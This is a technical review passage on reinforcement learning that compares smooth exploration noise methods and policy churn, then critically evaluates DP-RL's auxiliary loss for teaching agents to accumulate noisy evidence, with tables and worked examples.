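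Here μ is the policy's ordinary output, z(s) is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, and W is a random matrix that the agent redraws every n steps. The same state gets the same noise until the next draw. With n = 1 the noise is independent at each step, and a larger n makes it more correlated across steps.

In the tracking task, where the ideal policy is a = s, suppose z(s) = s. A draw of 0.3 then changes the policy to a = 1.3s for the next n steps, so the agent tries a slightly different policy instead of adding new noise to its action at every step.

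Raffin and colleagues tested this method, called generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), with SAC on four simulated robots. They updated the networks only between episodes so that the updates would not add to the jerkiness. Their continuity cost ranges from 0 for a constant action to 100 for an action that jumps between its limits at every step.

| Exploration noise | Ant: return | Ant: continuity cost in training | Hopper: return | Hopper: continuity cost in training |
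|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 2.0 | 1,661 | 1.8 |
| Independent | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| OU | 2,849 | 2.3 | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 64 steps | 3,160 | 3.5 | 2,476 | 2.0 |
| gSDE, redrawn every episode | 3,044 | 2.6 | 2,503 | 1.8 |

Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise was smooth but reduced the return. Redrawing every eight steps gave smoother exploration than independent noise without lowering the return on these two robots. On Half-Cheetah, independent noise had a slightly higher average return (2,994 against 2,850).

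The advantage was clearer on a real robot neck moved by tendons. Raffin and colleagues had to cut short training with independent noise because it was damaging the tendons. With gSDE, the neck learned to reach its target poses in two hours.

López and Cruz found that agents using gSDE on four simulated manipulation tasks learned more slowly and ended with lower success rates than agents using independent noise. But López and Cruz redrew gSDE's noise matrix only once per episode, so the result is not evidence against redrawing it every eight steps.

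### Coloured noise

Coloured noise has power proportional to 1/f^β at frequency f, and the exponent β sets its correlation over time. White noise, whose samples are independent, has β = 0, pink noise has β = 1 and red noise has β = 2. In pink noise, a component at 25 Hz has 1/25 of the power of one at 1 Hz, and in red noise it has 1/625. To generate coloured noise, a program splits a long sequence of white noise into frequencies, multiplies each amplitude by f^(−β/2) and converts the result back into a sequence.

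In *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) found that pink noise significantly outperformed white and OU noise across a wide range of environments with SAC and MPO, and they recommended it as the default. In *Colored Noise in PPO*, Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2024) found that a colour between white and pink worked best for PPO. Stronger correlation helped when PPO collected data from more parallel simulations.

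*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst et al., 2026) compared several noise colours on 12 tasks and found less support for any single colour than earlier work had. Moderate fixed colours, including pink, beat white noise with SAC but not with TD3. Red and OU noise did worst overall. A schedule that raised β from 0.7 to 0.9 during training, modelled on babies' movements, had the highest average score, but it beat white noise in only 56% of paired runs.

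López and Cruz then tested 49 combinations of starting and final noise colour, using SAC on four tasks with sparse rewards. They did 30 training runs per task for each combination. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations of the white-noise runs, and the jerk column is relative to white noise.

| Noise | Learning efficiency | Final success | Jerk in training |
|---|---|---|---|
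| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pink | +0.35 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Red | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| White, changing to red | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Red, changing to white | +0.32 | +0.06 | 0.57 |
| gSDE, redrawn every episode | −0.75 | −0.52 | 0.44 |

The final colour of the exploration noise made no significant difference to learning, but ending with red noise instead of white reduced jerk by 40% to 51%, depending on the task. A likely reason is that SAC reduces its noise as training proceeds, so late noise still makes the robot's motion jerkier but contributes little to learning.

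López and Cruz recommend red noise as the default for robot learning with off-policy algorithms such as SAC and TD3, which can learn from actions chosen by other policies. This recommendation goes further than their evidence, because most of the gain in learning came from one task, moving a gripper to a target. When the arm had to pick up a block, learning was significantly slower with 15 of the 48 coloured schedules than with white noise. López and Cruz suggest that correlated noise can hold the gripper open or closed for too long.

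Their episodes also lasted only 50 to 100 steps. Over longer periods, red noise can push an agent to the edge of its space and keep it there. In *Latent Telepathy*, correlated noise on sideways movement left success at 51% when it was confined to the first 40 of 600 steps, but cut it to 10% when it lasted the whole episode.

### Does smoother exploration produce a smoother policy?

Smoother exploration does not by itself make the final policy smoother. López and Cruz note that the finished policy acts without noise, and they regard smoothing exploration and smoothing the policy as complementary. However, the noise also determines which experience the policy learns from, so it could still affect how smooth the final policy is, but they measured jerk only during training.

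Raffin and colleagues measured the jitter of finished policies on the robot neck as the average difference between one time step and the next. It was 0.20 degrees after training with gSDE and 0.38 degrees after training with a low-pass filter. They had no finished policy trained with independent noise for comparison, and the reward already included a small penalty for changes in action.

In some cases, smooth exploration could even teach a policy to oscillate. Suppose a policy a = ks in the tracking task learns from rewards that include the effect of the noise, and the reward is minus the squared gap. The next gap is then

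s_{t+1} = (1 − k) s_t − n_t

With independent noise, the best k is 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the current gap partly predicts the next noise value, so the policy can compensate by overcorrecting. The best k is then about 1.7, which more than halves the average squared gap compared with k = 1. But without the noise, this policy overshoots at every step, turning a gap of 1 into −0.7, then 0.49, and so on.

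This fits *Pink Noise LQR* (Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues, 2024), which analyses linear systems with quadratic costs and shows that noise changes the best policy near the goal but has a negligible effect far from it. TD3 and SAC should avoid this particular problem because their critics learn the value of taking the action the agent took and then following the policy without correlated noise.

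### Policy churn

Learning updates can also change an agent's behaviour without any added noise. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied this in agents that pick the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. They compared the greedy action before and after a single update in states from the agent's stored experience.

On 15 Atari games, each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At a rate of 10%, ten million updates would change the action in the average state a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

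Much of this change does not improve the policy. On Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped rising. Duplicate actions did not explain this churn. It stayed high with fixed training data or fixed learning targets, but fell sharply when the experimenters trained only a linear function instead of a deep network.

Schaul and colleagues attribute policy churn mainly to noisy updates in a network where each update can affect every state. Small action gaps make churn worse, and a learning rule that widened the gaps reduced it substantially.

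### When churn changes the actions within an episode

Churn is a change in the action a policy chooses in the same state after an update, whereas oscillation is a change of action from one step to the next. Churn causes oscillation only if the agent updates its network during an episode and uses the new version immediately.

DoubleDQN updates its network every 16 frames, or nearly four times a second in a game that runs at 60 frames a second. If the screen stayed the same and each update had a 9% chance of changing the greedy action, the updates alone would change the agent's action about once every three seconds.

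If training updates the network only between episodes, as in the experiments by Raffin and colleagues and by López and Cruz, churn cannot change the policy during an episode. PPO keeps its policy fixed while it collects a batch of experience, so the policy can change during an episode only if the episode continues into the next batch. Churn stops when training ends, but churn during training can still affect which policy the engineer ends up with, because stopping a few updates earlier or later may give a different one.

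### Churn as exploration

Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn helps agents explore. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time, but on many Atari games it still learned well when these random actions stopped after a brief initial phase. When the agent instead chose its actions with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, most of the churn disappeared from its behaviour and its score sometimes fell. Removing both the random actions and the churn made performance collapse in most games.

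Exploration through policy churn is probably more consistent than occasional random actions, because a changed preference can last for several steps, while the next greedy action often undoes a random one. But the agent needs far less churn than it has, since refreshing the acting network only about once every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

### Reducing churn

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) argues that churn harms learning. A change in the critic's values in one state alters the direction of the actor's update in that state, and the changed actor then alters the critic's next targets. Errors can therefore build up over many updates.

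Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and actions at each update and penalises changes in the network's output on it:

L = average of (Q_now(s, a) − Q_previous(s, a))²

If an update to other states changes a value at this state from 5.0 to 5.3, the penalty is 0.09. A similar penalty applies to the policy's outputs.

CHAIN reduced churn and improved learning with DoubleDQN on simplified Atari games and with PPO on most of the simulated robots tested. The gains were largest in big networks. With a PPO network four times as wide as usual, CHAIN raised the return on Ant from 3,014 to 4,917 and on a humanoid from 2,998 to 4,831. Penalising churn in the policy often helped TD3 and SAC, but penalising it in the critic helped only slightly.

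These results are consistent with the exploration hypothesis, because Schaul and colleagues removed churn only from the agent's behaviour, whereas CHAIN steadies the learning itself and leaves some churn in place. CHAIN also helped in most tests where agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data and could not explore, which suggests that steadier learning accounts for at least part of its benefit. The exceptions include one large maze, where the policy penalty lowered the score from 30.3 to 26.7, a difference within the range of error.

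Tang and Berseth measured returns and churn, not how often actions changed within an episode. Their penalty compares two versions of the network in the same state. It does not directly discourage different actions in consecutive states, so a policy can switch between left and right at every step and still have zero churn.

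## Training a policy to follow accumulated evidence

Most of the methods so far limit how far or how often an action changes. They do little to help an agent decide when to act on a noisy signal, because a smooth policy can still act on a brief spike or never act at all. The agent needs to collect enough evidence before it commits to an action. This section explains when reward alone favours waiting, then examines a method that trains a policy to follow a running record of the evidence.

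### Adding up noisy observations

Suppose an agent has to judge whether the world is in an up state or a down state from observations that are each +1 or −1. In the up state, 70% of observations are +1, and in the down state, 30% are. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* uses a task of this kind to study how people decide.

The standard way to combine the observations is to add up log-likelihood ratios. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, write the running total after n observations as

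y_n = y_{n−1} + ln( f₊(ξ_n) / f₋(ξ_n) )

Here ξ_n is the latest observation, and f₊ and f₋ are its probabilities in the up and down states. Each +1 adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and each −1 subtracts the same amount. If both states were equally likely at the start, the probability of "up" is 1/(1 + e^(−y)). After +1, −1, +1 and +1, the total y is 1.69 and the probability of "up" is 84%.

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald turned this sum into a decision rule, the sequential probability ratio test. The agent keeps observing until the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, then chooses the state that corresponds to that threshold. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

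In this example, a threshold is the number by which one kind of observation must outnumber the other. The values in the table are calculated with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a fixed penalty for each observation.

| Lead required | Accuracy | Average observations | Return, cost 0.02 | Return, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
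| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

At the lower cost, the best agent waits for a lead of three. At the higher cost, it settles for a lead of two.

The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this process, and psychologists use it to describe quick choices between two options. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) gives it as

dx = ϑ dt + s dW

The evidence x drifts at an average rate ϑ while random noise dW, scaled by s, pushes it up and down. The decision comes when x first reaches a or −a. A larger a makes decisions slower and more accurate.

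### Waiting pays only with some form of memory

An agent that sees only the current observation cannot compute the lead. Each observation points to the right state 70% of the time, however long the agent waits, so its best return at the lower cost is 0.68. An agent that keeps track of the lead can earn 0.80. It needs no smoothness term to make it wait, because waiting increases its return.

A task like this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations give only partial information about the true state. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) note in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that the best policy in general depends on the whole history of observations and actions, or on the belief, which is the probability of each state given that history. In the up–down task, the running total y is enough to compute the belief.

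A memoryless policy has to choose using an average over the states that could have produced the current observation o:

Q̄(o, a) = Σ_s P(s | o) Q(s, a)

How much a policy loses by having no memory depends on the task. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, point out that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory, but they found that memoryless policies did reasonably well on many standard problems.

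The best threshold can change over time. In the task in *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* (Huang and Rao, 2013), the policy must judge whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right, without knowing how strong the drift is. Maximising expected reward gives a policy that always waits at first, then chooses a direction on weaker and weaker evidence as time passes. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the drift is probably weak, and further watching would add little.

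When the reward changes at a known time, the best policy can commit abruptly rather than become gradually readier to act. Barendregt and colleagues calculated the best evidence thresholds for tasks where the reward for a correct answer changes in this way. If the reward starts very low and then rises, the agent should not answer before the rise, however sure it is. If the reward starts very high and then falls, the thresholds drop to zero just before the fall, so the agent should answer then with whatever evidence it has.

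### The price of waiting for information

In many tasks, some options disappear while the agent waits. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions that pass through stages. At each new stage the agent learns more, but some of its actions expire. For the actions that remain available, they compare three values:

- J_now is the value of choosing and acting now.
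- J_delay is the value of choosing now but acting at the next stage.
- J_adapt is the value of choosing and acting at the next stage, once the new information has arrived.

The information gain is J_adapt − J_delay, which is never negative. The agent loses at most c by carrying out the same action later. Waiting therefore improves on acting now by at least the information gain minus c.

Suppose a warehouse has to place a large or a small order, and demand is equally likely to be high or low. An order that matches demand earns 10, a mismatched one earns 4, and ordering late costs 1.

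| Accuracy of the later forecast | J_now | J_delay | J_adapt | Information gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 6 | 9 | 3 | Wait |
| 80% | 7 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | Wait |
| 60% | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 0.6 | Order now |

Liu and colleagues prove that if the information gain is at least as large as the delay cost, the agent can find an optimal decision among the actions about to expire, including moving on to the next stage. If the delay cost is larger, the agent must also consider any lasting action that is worth more than the best expiring one.

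One test of the rule used a stock-ordering task with a cheap supplier that closes before the forecast improves and an expensive one that stays open. Deferring orders from the expensive supplier cost nothing. PPO agents that had to defer these orders earned 132.5 more on test problems than agents that could place them early (95% confidence interval 57 to 213). Since an unrestricted agent can also choose to defer, the gain must come from easier learning.

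Requiring agents to always defer made learning easier even when the requirement was slightly suboptimal. With a surcharge of 1 on late orders, always deferring lowered the best achievable value by an average of 2.6 in a sample of states. Yet over full episodes, the trained agents that always deferred earned 209.9 more than the unrestricted ones. At higher surcharges, the unrestricted agents earned more.

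A designer applying the rule needs to know or bound the information gain and the loss from delay. The theory also assumes the agent's state already includes any past information the agent needs.

### Learning to accumulate from reward alone

An agent with memory can learn to accumulate evidence without any special loss. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on the moving-dots task from raw images. At each step, an agent could answer "left", answer "right" or wait. Its recurrent network carried an internal state from one step to the next.

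The agents answered correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a hand-built model that had to answer after one step of motion. Activity inside the networks built up faster when the motion was stronger and was consistent with a threshold that falls over time. Agents trained with a higher discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards by less, were slower and more accurate. The agents also changed their decisions during a trial, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

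Agents without recurrence also beat 80.3%, and they learned faster. Their internal activity suggests that they waited for one unusually clear sample and acted on it. This works when some observations are more informative than others, which is not the case in the up–down task. Accurate, well-timed answers therefore do not prove that an agent accumulates evidence. When tested with noise, agents trained only on noiseless motion did no better on average than the one-step model.

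An earlier study had much less success with a recurrent network. Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, used a guessing game with a hidden digit from 0 to 9. Each observation shows the hidden digit with probability 1 − ε and otherwise shows one of the other nine digits. A correct guess scores 30, minus 1 for each step of waiting. A wrong guess, or no guess within 30 steps, scores −30.

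The accumulator adds up the evidence for each digit and converts the totals into preferences with a softmax, which exponentiates each total and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. It guesses only when one preference passes a learned threshold. If every observation so far has been a 7, the preference for 7 is 0.69 after three observations and 0.94 after five. The table also includes a row, calculated from the rules, for an agent that guesses the first digit it sees.

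| Agent | ε = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the first digit seen | 30 | 18 | 6 | −6 | −18 |
| Recurrent network with a "wait" action | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |
| Accumulator, learned threshold | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Accumulator, learned threshold and evidence | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Accumulator, best threshold found by simulation | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |

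Agarwal and colleagues suggest that waiting is hard for a recurrent network because it has to output "wait" many times and then suddenly guess, perhaps in response to the same digit as before. But this does not explain why the network did worse than guessing at once in the two noisiest games, since guessing at the first step requires no waiting. The network had only 25 recurrent units, and its training included a strong bonus for random actions, so it was probably just badly trained. Wispinski and colleagues later showed that recurrent networks can learn to wait.

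### Dynamical Prior Reinforcement Learning

Dynamical Prior Reinforcement Learning (DP-RL), which Subaharan proposed in April 2026, tries to teach this kind of behaviour through the training loss. It leaves the reward and the policy network unchanged. During training, a separate formula turns the observed signal s_t into an auxiliary state z_t, and the loss pulls the probability of acting towards it:

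L = L_RL + 2 · E[ (p_θ(s_t) − z_t)² ]

L_RL is the ordinary REINFORCE loss, and p_θ(s_t) is the policy's probability of acting. The auxiliary state has a velocity v_t, so it tends to keep moving in the same direction:

z_t = α s_t + (1 − α) z_{t−1} + v_t

v_t = 0.6 (z_t − z_{t−1}) + 0.4 v_{t−1}

The rate α is 0.15 if the signal is at or above the previous state and 0.4 if it is below. Ignoring velocity, the state closes 15% of the gap to a higher signal at each step and 40% of the gap to a lower one, so confidence rises more slowly than it falls.

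Suppose the signal alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the velocity term, the state settles into a cycle between 0.44 and 0.46, below the midpoint of 0.5. Jitter around a decision threshold is therefore not enough to push the state over it.

The auxiliary state is closer to a moving average, in which old observations gradually lose weight, than to an accumulator like Wald's running total, which keeps growing while the evidence points one way. It has little of the hysteresis that a switching cost produces, because the state falls faster than it rises, which makes it easier to give up on acting than to build up to it.

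### Tracing the auxiliary state by hand

The two published equations are circular, because z_t depends on v_t and v_t depends on z_t. A program has to break the circle somehow, and the paper does not specify how. There are at least three options:

- Use the previous velocity v_{t−1} in the first equation, then update the velocity.
- Work out the velocity from the pull of the signal alone, α(s_t − z_{t−1}), then move the state by that pull plus the velocity.
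- Solve the two equations together.

Suppose the state starts at 0.2 with zero velocity, and the signal is 0.8 for three steps and then 0.2 for two. With the first option, at step 1 the state rises by 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, to 0.29, and the velocity becomes 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. At step 2 the signal adds 0.15 × 0.51 = 0.077 and the velocity adds 0.054, which brings the state to 0.42.

| Step | Signal | State, using previous velocity | State, velocity computed first | State, equations solved together |
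|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

The options produce very different targets. When the signal drops at step 4, the state hardly moves under the first option, loses more than a third of its value under the second, and loses more than half under the third.

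Two of the options also produce targets below 0 or above 1, which no probability can match. Solving the equations together gives a negative value at step 5. With the first option, if the signal stayed at 0.8, the state would pass 1 at the sixth step and peak at about 1.07. The published equations do not limit the state to the range from 0 to 1.

An earlier paper, *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026), describes a similar system that updates the velocity before the state. Its velocity rule is different, so DP-RL's update order can't be inferred from it. The state in that study tracked a chatbot's emotional tone through a 25-turn conversation that turned hostile and then friendly. It recovered in all five runs with an inertia setting of 0.8, but in none with 0.95, so too much inertia can stop a system from responding to a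 real change. For DP-RL, Subaharan reports that moderate changes to the constants made no qualitative difference, but gives no figures.

### The three tasks and the results

Subaharan compared DP-RL with plain REINFORCE on three tasks. In each, the agent observes one number between 0 and 1 at every step and either acts or does not.

- Drift is the task described earlier, in which a noisy signal starts to climb at a random time.
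- In Threshold Hover, the signal jitters around a threshold for a long time before crossing it for good.
- In Decision Window, the signal rises steadily, and acting earns a reward only within a certain period.

Training lasted 800 episodes. In the 40 evaluation episodes for each agent and task, Subaharan recorded only the probability of acting and carried out no actions. Each cell gives the value for plain REINFORCE, then the value for DP-RL.

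| Task | Largest one-step change in probability | Crossings of 0.5 | Variance of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.027 → 0.056 | 5.35 → 1.63 | 16.75 → 12.38 |
| Threshold Hover | 0.0049 → 0.042 | 0 → 2.3 | 0 → 15.6 |
| Decision Window | 0.0061 → 0.0345 | 0 → 1.75 | 0 → 11.58 |

Performance improved as expected only on Drift, where crossings fell by about 70% and the variance of decision time also fell. On the other two tasks, all three measures rose. The largest change in probability rose on every task, by a factor of 2 to 9.

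Subaharan attributes the plain agents' zeros in Threshold Hover and Decision Window to inactivity. The DP-RL agents became more likely to act as the signal rose, so on this reading their larger changes are a useful response to evidence. Subaharan also concludes that DP-RL does more than smooth the policy, since smoothing would have reduced the changes.

The plain agents may have learned little on these two tasks, but the measurements do not show that they were inactive. REINFORCE samples its actions during training, so an agent can act even if its probability of acting never reaches 0.5. With a constant 5% chance of acting at each step, it would act at least once in 99% of 100-step episodes.

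Sampling also creates a problem for the gradual build-up that DP-RL encourages. An agent whose probability of acting stays at 10% for 20 steps has an 88% chance of acting during that time. If acting early is penalised, a gradual rise from zero could reduce the reward, and the best policy would keep the probability near zero until the right moment. Letting the agent act only when the probability passes a threshold could avoid this after training, but the study did not test it.

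### What a policy without memory can learn

The most serious difficulty is that the policy sees only the current signal. The auxiliary state depends on the history, so the same signal can come with many different targets. Let m(s) be the average auxiliary state over all the times the signal equals s. The auxiliary loss then splits into two parts:

E[(p(s) − z)²] = E[(p(s) − m(s))²] + E[(z − m(s))²]

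The policy cannot affect the second part. It minimises the first by outputting m(s), the average target for each signal. If a signal of 0.5 comes equally often with a state of 0.3 on the way up and 0.7 on the way down, the best output is 0.5 in both cases, which loses all the information about direction.

The same thing happens in the trace above. With the first option, the signal 0.8 occurs with states of 0.29, 0.42 and 0.58, which average 0.43. The signal 0.2 occurs with states of 0.56 and 0.46, which average 0.51. Because the state lags behind the signal, a policy fitted to those five steps would be more likely to act on the low signal than the high one. Longer episodes should mostly restore the right order, but the policy would still have no memory.

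DP-RL therefore cannot teach this network to accumulate evidence or show hysteresis. In Drift, the agent should ignore a brief spike and respond to a lasting climb. If both produce a reading of 0.7, a memoryless policy must respond to them with the same probability.

The plain agent also cannot track elapsed time, because with the network described in the paper, its probability can change only when the signal changes. Subaharan describes the agent's steadily rising probability in Drift as a timing-based strategy, largely independent of the signal. A simpler explanation is that the curve averages 40 episodes in which the signal starts to climb at different times, so the average signal also rises gradually.

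The fall in crossings of 0.5 in Drift, from 5.35 to 1.63, may also have a simple explanation. If a memoryless policy's probability rises with the signal, it crosses 0.5 exactly when the signal crosses one fixed level. DP-RL could simply have moved that level away from the values where the signal jitters. For example, if the signal reads 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.70, a policy whose level is 0.50 crosses three times, while one whose level is 0.55 crosses once. Moving the level might also make the agent respond later to real changes, but the study did not measure that delay.

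The rise in the largest one-step change fits the same explanation. DP-RL seems to have made the policy respond more steeply to the signal, a change that does not require the policy to use history.

### Missing returns and missing controls

Subaharan reports no returns, explaining that the aim was to study the pattern of decisions and not to improve performance. Without returns, readers cannot tell whether DP-RL's decisions were better. For example, an agent in Decision Window could build up confidence gradually and still miss the window. The paper also omits the size of the rewards, so it is unclear how strong a weight of 2 on the auxiliary loss is compared with the rest of the training signal.

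Supporting the claim that DP-RL differs from smoothing requires comparing it with a smoothing method, such as CAPS's temporal penalty. A comparison with agents that hardly respond cannot support the claim, because almost any method that made those agents respond would increase the changes in probability.

The study did not include a control that replaced z_t in the loss with the raw signal s_t. Like z_t, s_t would give the policy a target at every step, regardless of reward, and that target would rise with the signal. If this control produced similar results, the velocity and the two rates would have contributed nothing.

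The 40 evaluation episodes also show how the measures vary with the signal, but not between training runs. The paper appears to use one trained network for each agent and task. REINFORCE is known for noisy updates, so a second run of the plain agent might have learned to respond in Threshold Hover, or stayed inactive in Drift.

### A fairer comparison

The first change would be to give the policy a memory, either with a recurrent network or by adding z_t to its input. It could then respond differently to the same signal after different histories, and the auxiliary loss could teach what its design intends. But Wispinski and colleagues found that a recurrent network can learn to accumulate evidence from reward alone, so the plain agent would need the same memory. Several agents would help to separate the possible causes of any improvement:

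| Agent | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, reward only | Whether reward is enough to teach accumulation |
| Recurrent, with an output penalty | Whether smoothing has the same effect |
| Recurrent, with the raw signal as target | Whether any target that rises with the signal would do |
| Recurrent, with the auxiliary state as target | What the full method achieves |
| Memoryless, with the auxiliary state as an input | Whether access to the history is enough without the extra loss |

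Each agent would need several training runs. Besides the return, the useful measures are how often an agent acts before the real change and how long it takes to act afterwards.

Statistics also offers a standard to compare with. The cumulative sum test, which dates from 1954, detects a rise in a noisy signal by adding up how far each reading exceeds an allowance k, without letting the total fall below zero:

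S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − k)

Suppose the signal normally stays around 0.3, the allowance is 0.4, and the agent acts when the total reaches 0.6.

| Reading | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The single spike to 0.7 does not trigger the action, but the smaller, longer rise that follows does. A memoryless policy that acted on readings of 0.6 or more would have acted on the spike. In Drift, a recurrent agent that accumulates evidence well should come close to this test's balance between false alarms and delay. If the auxiliary loss is useful, it should help the agent do so in fewer episodes.
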